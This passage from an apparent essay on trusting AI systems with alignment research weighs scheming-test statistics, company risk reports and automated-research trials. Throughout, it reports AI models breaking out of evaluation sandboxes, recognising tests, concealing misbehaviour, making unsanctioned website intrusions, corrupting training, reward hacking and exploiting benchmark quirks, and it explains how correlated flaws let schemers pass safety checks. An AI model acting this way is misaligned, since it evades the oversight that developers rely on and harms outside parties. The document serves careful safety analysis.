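In the second row, a system might have no interest in power and still sabotage research it objects to, or put little effort into work that its training never rewarded. Having no wish to take over is a weaker condition than being wholly well-meaning, which would rule out both behaviors. None of the grounds rules out honest mistakes, so even a perfect proof of safety would not establish the reliability premise.

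### Being safe and being judged safe

A company can't directly check whether its model is a schemer. It has to rely on safety tests, which an unsafe model could pass.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is a schemer. The company has a test that catches 80% of schemers and wrongly flags 5% of other models. Of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be schemers, and the test would catch 80 of them and pass 20. Of the 900 others, it would flag 45 and pass 855. So 875 models would pass, 20 of them schemers, and the chance that a model is a schemer after it has passed is:

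20 / (20 + 855) ≈ 2.3%

The test has reduced the risk by more than three quarters, to 2.3%. Whether that is low depends on the question. A 97.7% chance is ample for concluding that AI systems will probably be safe enough to do the research later, and it exceeds the roughly 95% that each premise needs for AI's chance of success to reach 0.8. But a company deciding whether to give the model access to all its research faces about a 1 in 44 chance that the model is a schemer.

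A system's inability to take over can make up for some of this doubt. If a schemer that passed the test would have a 5% chance of taking over, the chance of takeover is 2.3% × 5%, or roughly 0.1%. But if the same schemer would have a 50% chance of spoiling some important research, the chance of that is about 1.1%. These figures are also invented, but they show how the same system could pose little takeover risk and still be a poor choice for an important experiment.

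A second test helps only if it fails on different models. If it has the same accuracy and its errors are independent of the first test's, it reduces the chance of scheming to about 0.5%. If both tests miss exactly the same schemers, then all 20 pass again, and the chance stays at about 2.4% however well the second test seemed to work on its own. (It even rises very slightly, because the second test wrongly removes a few harmless models.)

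The 80% catch rate is also hard to estimate. Researchers can measure how often a test catches models that they trained to scheme, but a model that develops scheming without being trained to may behave differently, and it may recognise the test. If the catch rate is really 40%, then 60 schemers pass, and a model that passes has a 6.6% chance of being a schemer. If schemers pass as often as other models, that chance is 10%, the same as before the test.

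A model can score better on a safety test because it behaves better or because it is better at recognising tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Most of the scenarios had no solution within the sandbox. Mythos 5 went outside it in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%. The model's behaviour may well have improved, but Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

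### What Anthropic's risk reports conclude

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains why the company thinks its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The report covers models the company had by 15 July, including Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that it used only internally. Anthropic rated the risk as "low".

That rating is worse than the one in February, when Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 called the risk "very low but not negligible". According to the September system card, the change reflects greater uncertainty after incidents in which models behaved badly during cybersecurity evaluations.

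The risk Anthropic assessed in August is broader than takeover. It covers cases where a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, in a way that makes great harm more likely later. The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the eight pathways Anthropic considered. Two of them, widespread sandbagging and targeted attempts to undermine particular work, concern safety research. Others include escaping the company's control and influencing government decisions.

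For these pathways, Anthropic divides the risk into misalignment that it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each type the risk is a product:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

The three types of misalignment get low ratings for different reasons. Known misalignment certainly occurs, but the company thinks that its models misbehave to finish their tasks and that the expected harm is small. The company considers widespread unknown misalignment very unlikely because training, tests or earlier models should have revealed it, but is only moderately confident that it could prevent the harm if it were wrong. It is less sure that misalignment limited to particular situations is rare, since tests might never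 produce those situations. For this type, it relies more on how many things a model would have to get right to cause a catastrophe, and on the chance that people would catch at least one of several attempts.

Much of this depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to assess them. If the models can't hide misbehaviour well, finding none is good evidence that there is little of it. That evidence is much weaker if they can hide it, just as passing a test is weaker evidence that a model isn't scheming when the test catches 40% of schemers instead of 80%.

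So Anthropic relies on a mixture of inability and lack of motive, and its evidence about motive depends partly on inability. Its earlier reports also relied on inability. An important reason for confidence in the *2025 pilot risk report* was that Anthropic's models could not reliably carry out complex sabotage. That reason gets weaker as models become better researchers. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news article, reports that Mythos 5.2 was better at concealment than earlier Claude models in several of Anthropic's evaluations, though Anthropic still considered its absolute performance low enough to support the overall case for safety. In the September system card, Anthropic had already reported weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 might be harder to monitor.

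Outside reviewers have mostly accepted the rating while questioning the reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call the review relatively lightweight because it drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

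In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz doubts that ruling out eight pathways rules out everything else, since Anthropic chose the pathways itself and planned for them. He also doubts that the company would notice serious misbehaviour. In one evaluation, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, which led to three intrusions into real websites, and the company found out only through a later review. The threat model also leaves out honest mistakes. Mowshowitz thinks it should include harm that a system causes incidentally, such as the recent failures at OpenAI in which models corrupted part of the training process and some safety research with it. Even so, after reading the system card for Mythos 5.2, he tentatively agreed in November that the risk of misalignment was still low (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

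The safety premise, however, is about the systems that will do the research, but the August report assesses only models that already existed. If Anthropic is right that its models were still well below its human researchers, then its "low" risk rating applies to systems that can't yet do most of the research. METR disputes how far below they were. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much deeper access, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. But METR thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI development. As the models become more useful, the case for their safety has to depend more on their motives, which are harder to test than their abilities.

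## Whether people can judge the research AI systems produce

An AI system that does research without posing a danger is still of little use if its research is wrong and nobody notices. As long as people check the work, its reliability depends on them as much as on the AI system. They need to be able to recognise good research, even if they couldn't do it themselves. That may be hard in alignment, a young field whose experts, as Carlsmith notes, still disagree about which existing work is good.

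### The ignorant client

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), alignment researcher John Wentworth expects the people delegating the research to be the main weak point. He starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

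A client like this can't specify the task or tell whether the expert has done it. A dishonest expert can deliberately hand over flawed work that looks right. An honest one may guess wrong about what the client wants, or both may wrongly believe they have understood each other. Trial and error doesn't help, because the client never sees that anything went wrong.

Even choosing an expert takes some expertise. A car company whose managers have no taste can't reliably hire a good designer. People who train an AI system on their own feedback face the same problem. If they can't tell expert writing on alignment from confident nonsense, they will reward both.

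Wentworth gives an example in which nobody is dishonest. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed, and it gives a reassuring answer. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds that it was only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Because the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone, their boss trusts the answer. The inspection was accurate, but the answer had nothing to do with whether the plan was good. Wentworth expects this mistake to be obvious to at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment to AI, and thinks real failures would be subtler.

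Wentworth therefore says anyone who hopes to hand alignment to AI should learn more about alignment, especially the hard problem of aligning systems much smarter than people. A little more understanding usually makes someone a somewhat better client. If this is right, human research done now is valuable partly because it makes people better judges of later AI research.

Jonathan Paulson replied in the comments on Wentworth's post that the argument proves far too much. People outsource thinking all the time, because it is often easier to be confident that someone has done a job correctly than to do it. Tim Cook couldn't design an iPhone alone, yet Apple makes them. Wentworth answered that in most successful outsourcing, the client could have done the work, really only wants to impress non-experts, or is buying something standard, such as a simple will. Patients are poor judges of medical treatment,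 but doctors can tell, to some extent, when a colleague is getting it wrong. Alignment has no comparable group of experienced practitioners, because nobody has aligned a system much smarter than people.

The disagreement is mostly about how easily people can see failure. Wentworth's uncle, who works in the septic business, hired someone to write an app for keeping track of customers, and it turned out slow and buggy. Another commenter pointed out that the uncle could see this without knowing how to program. Similarly, a commenter called DirectedEvolution argued that President Kennedy didn't need to understand rockets to see that astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home. But Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine by offering a reward, because nobody at the time had a standard way to test whether a treatment worked. DirectedEvolution agreed that there is currently no such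 test for alignment as a whole, though people can already check some parts of it.

DirectedEvolution added that if people can't recognise a correct solution to alignment, they can't trust one that a person proposes either. A later review of the post argued that if validating an idea weren't generally easier than coming up with it, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anybody. This limits how far Wentworth's argument can restore the case for human research. If people can't judge solutions, that undermines human research as well as AI research. It favours human research only if people judge each other's work better than they judge an AI system's, or if doing the research improves their judgement. Wentworth relies on the second condition, since human expertise can grow.

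### What makes research easy or hard to judge

Carlsmith sorts research by how easily people can evaluate it. The easiest kind aims to raise or lower a number, such as a language model's error in predicting internet text. Capabilities research includes a lot of this work, and alignment research includes some, such as efforts to reduce how often a model cheats on its tasks.

"Normal science" is harder to judge, because no single number shows whether an experiment was well designed, whether an explanation fits the data or what else it predicts. Further experiments usually settle these questions, as do proofs in mathematics. People have a good record of reaching agreement this way, though they do less well where experiments are difficult, as in economics. Carlsmith counts most empirical alignment research as normal science and thinks it has some advantages over biology, because researchers can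 look inside an AI model, change it, and run experiments at the speed of a computer.

People can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, predictions about the long-term future and some political debates, where disagreements can last for centuries. In alignment, conceptual research includes deciding which dangers to plan for and writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Work belongs in this category if there is no good way to test it, however much original thought it requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could check it with mathematics and observations.

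Companies also want AI systems to do biology and design products, so they have commercial reasons to solve many of the same evaluation problems. Carlsmith takes only a little comfort from this. If bad AI research ruins a training run, the company can start again, but a flawed safety case may lead to a catastrophe that leaves no second chance. Companies may also automate capabilities research first and turn to the other sciences only once they have much more powerful models, which are more likely to be schemers.

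People can also judge research by how it was produced. Most readers of a textbook on string theory can't check its claims, but they can find out who wrote it and who reviewed it. People combine this information with what they read. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing it. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be very weak evidence, because a superintelligence could invent it.

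Reviewers usually have good reason to think that a human researcher is trying to get things right. They have less reason to think this of an AI system, which may have learned to tell reviewers what they want to hear. So even if an AI system's paper is as good as a human expert's, reviewers may need to examine it more closely.

### Using checkable research to check the rest

Carlsmith's plan is to automate empirical alignment research first, then use the automated researchers to find better ways of judging conceptual research. They could run very many experiments in which the experimenters know the right answer but the participants do not.

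In one such experiment, one AI system argues for the true answer to a question and another for a false one, and researchers measure how often an uninformed judge picks the true answer. In another, developers keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce them. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find mistakes they had missed. To test predictions about the future, they could train a model only on older data and score its forecasts of what has happened since. Methods that do well in these experiments would be candidates for judging work on questions whose answers nobody knows.

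Automated researchers could also study how a model's behaviour changes as tasks get harder. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. This evidence is much weaker if the model is scheming, since a schemer could behave well on exactly the problems that people can grade.

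Using AI alignment research to make AI alignment research trustworthy may look circular. Carlsmith replies that people might build an AI system that does conceptual research without making major conceptual advances themselves, just as they wouldn't necessarily need to do a lot of physics to build one that does physics. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that this is possible for a first human-level alignment researcher, but assumes that safe superintelligence will require conceptual work that nobody can test straight away. Judging whether even the first AI researcher is safe is partly conceptual, because it requires combining very different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

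A more serious difficulty is that normal science already depends on conceptual judgement. For example, two laboratories might measure how quickly nerve cells reabsorb a chemical messenger after releasing it. One gets 1 millisecond, the other gets 10, and both get the same results when they repeat their experiments. The first laboratory measured how long the chemical takes to disappear from the gap between the cells and assumed that reabsorption removes it, but most of it drifts away. Repeating the measurement would never reveal this mistake, because the measurement was accurate, so somebody had to ask whether the laboratory was measuring the right thing.

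This is still normal science by Carlsmith's definition, since a further experiment can test the suspicion once somebody has it. But an AI system that reviews a paper may not raise it. If the system points out a hidden assumption, people can usually check whether it is right, but they have no equally direct way to check a report that the paper has no such problem. They could plant errors and count how many the system finds, but errors that people know how to plant may be easier to find than those nobody has thought of.

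Many results in empirical alignment research depend on benchmarks. AI systems could run thousands of careful, reproducible experiments that raise a model's honesty score, but the score could be measuring something other than honesty. In that case, Carlsmith's plan would produce convincing but mistaken evidence about which oversight methods work.

### Errors that survive checking

Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, give the most detailed version of this worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They concentrate on research that is wrong but convinces everyone. They leave out the possibility that the AI systems doing the research are scheming. They also leave out the possibility that the research fails to find a way to align the next system, because people would then at least know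 that it had failed.

Each round of research in their model ends with an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming, which they call an "overall safety assessment". It may be a safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. The assessment must show a low risk and be calibrated, so that out of many agents rated 1% likely to scheme, about 1% are schemers. If the next agent will also do alignment research, the assessment must estimate whether people can judge that research well enough to assess the agent after it.

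Bowkis and colleagues use Leike's 2024 distinction between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks, which don't. People may still judge a fuzzy task reliably. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't specify how. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about the "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Asking more reviewers reduces random errors but doesn't remove a bias they all share.

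Measuring alignment is a task of this type. Nobody can safely put a powerful AI system in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so researchers use proxies such as tests of honesty, experiments on models they have trained to misbehave, and signals from inside the model. Someone then has to judge what these results imply about the real system. Deciding which lines of research to fund and combining many results into one assessment are also tasks of this type.

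Work that looks clear-cut requires similar judgements. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret ambiguous transcripts. In the early stages of automation, people would still make most of the important judgements. Later, agents would invent new metrics and write much of the safety assessment, and people would act more like a funding body that evaluates the results of its grants.

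Scientists have often recovered from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Physicists could correct the mistake because wrong ideas eventually led to wrong predictions. In alignment, the wrong prediction might be that a system is safe to deploy, and people might discover the error only after deploying it.

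Charlie Griffin (2026), who works with Bowkis and colleagues, describes this in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient tests it directly but may kill the patient, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may be misleading. Developers who want an AI system to make money can move gradually from safe tests to direct ones, giving it a virtual trading account, then a real one, then a company to run. Griffin thinks alignment might have no such intermediate steps.

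How bad this is depends partly on how much each AI system differs from the one before. If the differences are small, misbehaviour in today's model is fairly direct evidence about the next one, and people can learn from it before the stakes become too high. Earlier successes are much weaker evidence if a new model can suddenly do something that makes old tests irrelevant, such as hide its intentions well.

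### Why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones

All this would be a problem even if people did all the research. It matters for the value of human research mainly if AI systems make it worse, and Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that they will.

Developers train AI systems by rewarding work that human reviewers approve of, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in some body of research and reviewers catch 80 of them. Further training then eliminates 90% of the errors that reviewers can catch but none of the others. The agent now makes 28 errors, of which reviewers catch 8 and miss 20, the same number they missed before. Because they find so few errors, they may conclude that the agent has become very reliable. If the company then has it do five times as much research, the reviewers will miss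 100 errors.

AI systems also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", a filename the model being tested can see. That mistake is easy to fix once somebody notices it. Other clues may be too subtle for a human reviewer to notice, since models can sometimes identify who or what wrote a text from very slight evidence.

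Some correct arguments about superintelligence may also be too difficult for people to follow, perhaps because they use concepts that people don't have. Reviewers would then be unable to find the errors in incorrect arguments of the same kind. There will also be far more research to read. Reviewers miss more errors when they hurry, and each new paper adds connections to other papers that somebody has to track.

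The remaining reason is that copies of one model share its faults, so they tend to make the same mistake in different papers. This problem becomes more serious once agents design the metrics as well as trying to score well on them, because a flaw in one metric affects all the later research that uses it.

People may partly protect themselves by trusting AI research less. They know that AI systems make errors, even if they don't know where the errors are, so a million AI-written papers might persuade them only as much as a few thousand human ones would. Errors would then mainly waste effort and be less likely to cause a disaster. But this works only if people discount the research by about the right amount. Discounting each paper separately is also not enough, because the papers may all be wrong for the same reason.

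### Ten tests with one shared flaw

A safety assessment can fail even when every paper behind it is sound given its own assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each of which provides evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they show that scheming is very unlikely. But if all ten rely on the same theory about why AI assistants behave as they do, and that theory is wrong, all ten may be worthless.

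The effect is very large. Suppose that each of ten tests would miss a bad model 30% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that makes every one of them miss. The chance that all ten miss becomes:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.000006 ≈ 0.1

That is one in ten, about 17,000 times as high. The table shows how little the later tests contribute.

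| Number of tests | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.0% |

Suppose people think a new agent has a 10% chance of being a schemer, harmless agents always pass, and this one passes all ten tests. They will put the remaining chance of scheming below one in a million if they treat the tests as independent, but at about 1 in 91 if they allow for the shared flaw. Both estimates use the same test results, none of which is wrong.

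Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the general point about any argument that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Such an argument only gives the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The reader should then put the overall chance at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

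The chance that the report is seriously flawed may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so serious flaws are probably more common. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw shared by all ten tests would make the chance that they all miss about 170 times as high as the estimate that assumes they fail independently.

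More tests of the same type would barely reduce the one in ten chance, but different types of test would reduce it much more. If the ten tests were split into two groups of five, each with an independent 10% chance of a shared flaw, the chance that all ten miss would fall to about 1%. Halving the chance of a shared flaw would also help far more than doubling the number of tests. AI systems are well suited to producing more tests, but they may be less suited to producing tests that fail for different reasons if copies of one model design them all.

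Nobody knows the chance of a shared flaw, and some connections between papers are hard to see. Researchers can easily tell that two papers use the same interpretability technique, but they may not notice an assumption that the whole field takes for granted. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them appear related, and that the connections can change suddenly. For example, many papers might assume that a model can't deliberately influence its own training. If the next model learns to do so, the conclusions of all those papers fail at once.

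Financial analysts had a similar problem before 2008. Their estimates of how likely mortgages were to default together relied on data from years when house prices had mostly risen, and those estimates proved wrong when prices fell across the country. More careful arithmetic with the same data would not have helped much.

A company could reduce the problem by basing its assessment on a few important papers, but if an AI agent picks them, people have to trust its choice. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes draw the connections between pieces of evidence as a network of probabilities, a technique that Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing. This makes known connections explicit but can't include ones nobody has thought of.

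### Training AI systems for work that people can't grade

Since human approval is an unreliable guide and people may not get a second attempt, Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI agents need to do these hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time. They see two main ways to train such agents and think both have unsolved problems.

One approach is generalisation, in which developers train an agent on a related task that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over. For example, if they want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. To do this well, the agent may have to learn a lot about what makes models behave as they do. But if the existing tests are poor measures of honesty, the agent will learn to predict poor measures. Developers also can't directly check whether the skill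 has carried over, because they can't grade the experiments the agent designs.

Some people expect that training on enough checkable tasks will give AI systems good judgement in general, and cite how well models already do on fuzzy tasks such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are fairly good judges of writing, so developers could train that skill directly. Models' success at writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks on which human judges are biased. To trust that good judgement will generalise to those tasks, developers would need either a theory that predicts it or a better way to grade the difficult work.

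Scalable oversight is meant to use AI systems to help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. Most proposals break a hard question into easier ones. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a piece of research until they narrow their disagreement to a point small enough for a person to judge.

Carlsmith doubts that people can judge research in every subject by dividing it into small pieces and listening to AI systems debate each one. Even with this method, a large group of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory. Human experts might likewise be unable to evaluate superhuman research. But the first automated researchers only need to match the best human researchers, which makes their work considerably easier to evaluate.

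Bowkis and colleagues raise two further problems. First, breaking up the question helps only if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, and some of them still require difficult judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent. Second, the answers have to be combined. A single false step defeats a deductive argument, so a debate can focus on that step. But a safety assessment combines many probabilities that depend on each other, like the results of the ten tests, and existing methods have no satisfactory way to do this.

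Several experiments have been proposed. Non-experts could try out oversight methods on questions that are hard for them but easy for specialists, who would then score the answers. AI agents could try to continue research projects that people finished after the agents' training cutoff. An agent could also condense a large body of research into a few new results, leaving people with less to read and fewer connections to work out. Researchers would score these results by how well a separate agent could use them to predict the original conclusions.

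Joshua Clymer is more hopeful in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* (2025). Clymer answers an objection he calls "garbage-in, garbage-out", which he attributes to Wentworth and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. The objection is that people want AI to work on alignment because they don't know how to do it themselves, so an AI system trained on their judgements will repeat their mistakes in a more polished form.

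Clymer argues that people can reward good methods of inquiry without knowing the right conclusions. Graders would look at how an agent revises its conclusions in response to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. Developers would choose questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like gun control, where graders might reward agents for agreeing with them. They would train several agents in slightly different ways and have them research and debate important questions together.

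Developers would also test whether the method works. They could leave everything after 2020 out of the training data, then check whether the agents make better forecasts than people and rediscover the main results of the following years, including those in alignment. The agents can make some mistakes as long as they reach better conclusions than people would have reached without them.

This is a good answer to the claim that AI systems can't learn more than their teachers know. Students regularly surpass their teachers, in part because they also find out from experience when they are wrong. It is a weaker answer to Bowkis and colleagues, because good reasoning is itself hard to grade. One commenter on Clymer's post said that critics who complain of "slop" mean work that is subtly bad and hard to tell apart from good work. Training an agent to look like a careful thinker may produce one that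 only looks careful. Clymer replied that an agent trained to find subtle mistakes should find them, at least to the extent that people can. That doesn't address the mistakes that graders systematically miss.

The tests on past research are also limited because they show how an agent behaves on questions that people have already answered, and it might behave differently on new ones. Clymer accepts that agents could start telling people what they want to hear when the work gets too hard to grade, and that the method fails if the agents are seriously misaligned to begin with. Having several agents debate each other provides less protection than it appears to. If they learned from nearly the same data and the same graders, they may agree because they share a flaw.

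The standard is lower if AI systems only need to speed up research that people still check. In the discussion of Clymer's post, one commenter thought that cheap, fast agents able to complete week-long machine-learning tasks could make safety work five to ten times as fast, even if they never had an interesting idea. Another replied that such tasks would have to make up more than 90% of the work. The arithmetic mostly supports this. If AI systems do a fraction f of the work instantly and people do the rest at the usual speed, the research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. A fivefold increase requires f = 0.8 and a tenfold increase requires f = 0.9, or more if people spend time checking the results. If half of alignment research is work that only people can be trusted to do, delegating the rest will at most double the speed of the research.

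## How well AI systems have done safety research so far

How much delegation can speed up safety research depends partly on which parts of the work AI systems can already do. In 2026, several groups tested this by giving AI agents real research problems. The agents generally did well when a computer could score each attempt within minutes, and badly when an expert had to read and judge the finished work.

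### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The trial that Anthropic published in April concerned "weak-to-strong supervision", a small-scale version of the problem of overseeing AI systems smarter than people. A weak model, standing in for people, teaches a stronger one by showing it what it considers ideal answers. The strong model may simply copy its teacher, mistakes included, or it may learn what the teacher was trying to show it and do better. The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

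PGR = (strong model's score after weak teaching − weak teacher's score) / (strong model's best possible score − weak teacher's score)

A weak teacher might answer 60% of questions correctly, while the strong model would reach 80% after training on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 65% after training on the teacher's answers, it has closed 5 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.25.

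Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising methods from earlier research and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. Each copy had a place to run code, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that returned a PGR for each idea. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

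If the two human researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total working time. People also chose the problem, the models and the score, and gave each agent a slightly different starting point. Without those different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR just under three times the researchers' PGR. But the agents did much worse when Anthropic prescribed a fixed sequence of steps.

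Anthropic's agents had found these methods on chat tasks, so Anthropic tried the best two on mathematics and coding. The best one reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. Anthropic then used the best method to train Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and found no statistically significant improvement. This is weak evidence that nothing the agents found would work on a large model, because Anthropic tested only one idea, with a simple way of scoring. But Anthropic also observed that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they worked with.

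Anthropic explains the high score by saying that trying many ideas can make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. This is plausible when a server can score a bad idea using little time or compute, but trying many ideas helps less when an agent must work for a week to get a single score.

### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

The August trial, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), made it harder for agents to succeed through such peculiarities. In it, Claude tried to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure in small models. For each failure, four agents surveyed the existing research, and then five others running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

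An agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks and shared the result with the other agents. It disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

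For each benchmark, the program calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero.

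The table shows the best result for each failure, from the first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
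| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in a trick | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Acts harmfully or covertly to gain an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
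| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These figures are somewhat too high because each is the best of roughly 150 scores, and some scores are high by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and luck gave their scores a standard deviation of about 3 points, the top score would still be about 8 points above the average.

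The other tests are therefore more informative. For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and in all ten cases the top method beat the untrained model on it. They also applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. They then used Petri, an automated auditor that converses with a model to try to provoke bad behaviour. The methods reduced this behaviour in almost every comparison. When agents worked towards just one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, which suggests that the variety of benchmarks mattered.

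The models in these tests were small, with at most about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues ran two groups of 12 agents for a week on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and the agents reduced all ten failures together. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would last through the long reinforcement learning that companies now use to teach models other tasks.

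### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures, and their ideas covered seven of the ten. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Running five agents for that long cost about $130 in model fees, at $4 an hour each, while paying a researcher $150 an hour for the full eight hours cost $1,200.

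But each researcher had to submit an idea without testing it. Chen and colleagues implemented it as written, and the researcher couldn't see a score or revise the idea. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact. A researcher who could run the experiment once would probably have noticed the problem and changed something. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison with human researchers. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

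In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, but all 60 runs began with a survey of what people had already published, so both could draw on human research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique that human researchers published in 2023. When they removed the literature survey from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap it closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They ran each version only once, so this is suggestive at best, but it is some evidence against the premise that human work adds little to what AI systems will produce.

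The revised paper's title drops the word "Reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The abstract now says that the methods "largely" preserve the models' general capability and calls the human ideas "one-shot". The results support these more modest claims.

### Working on a stronger model

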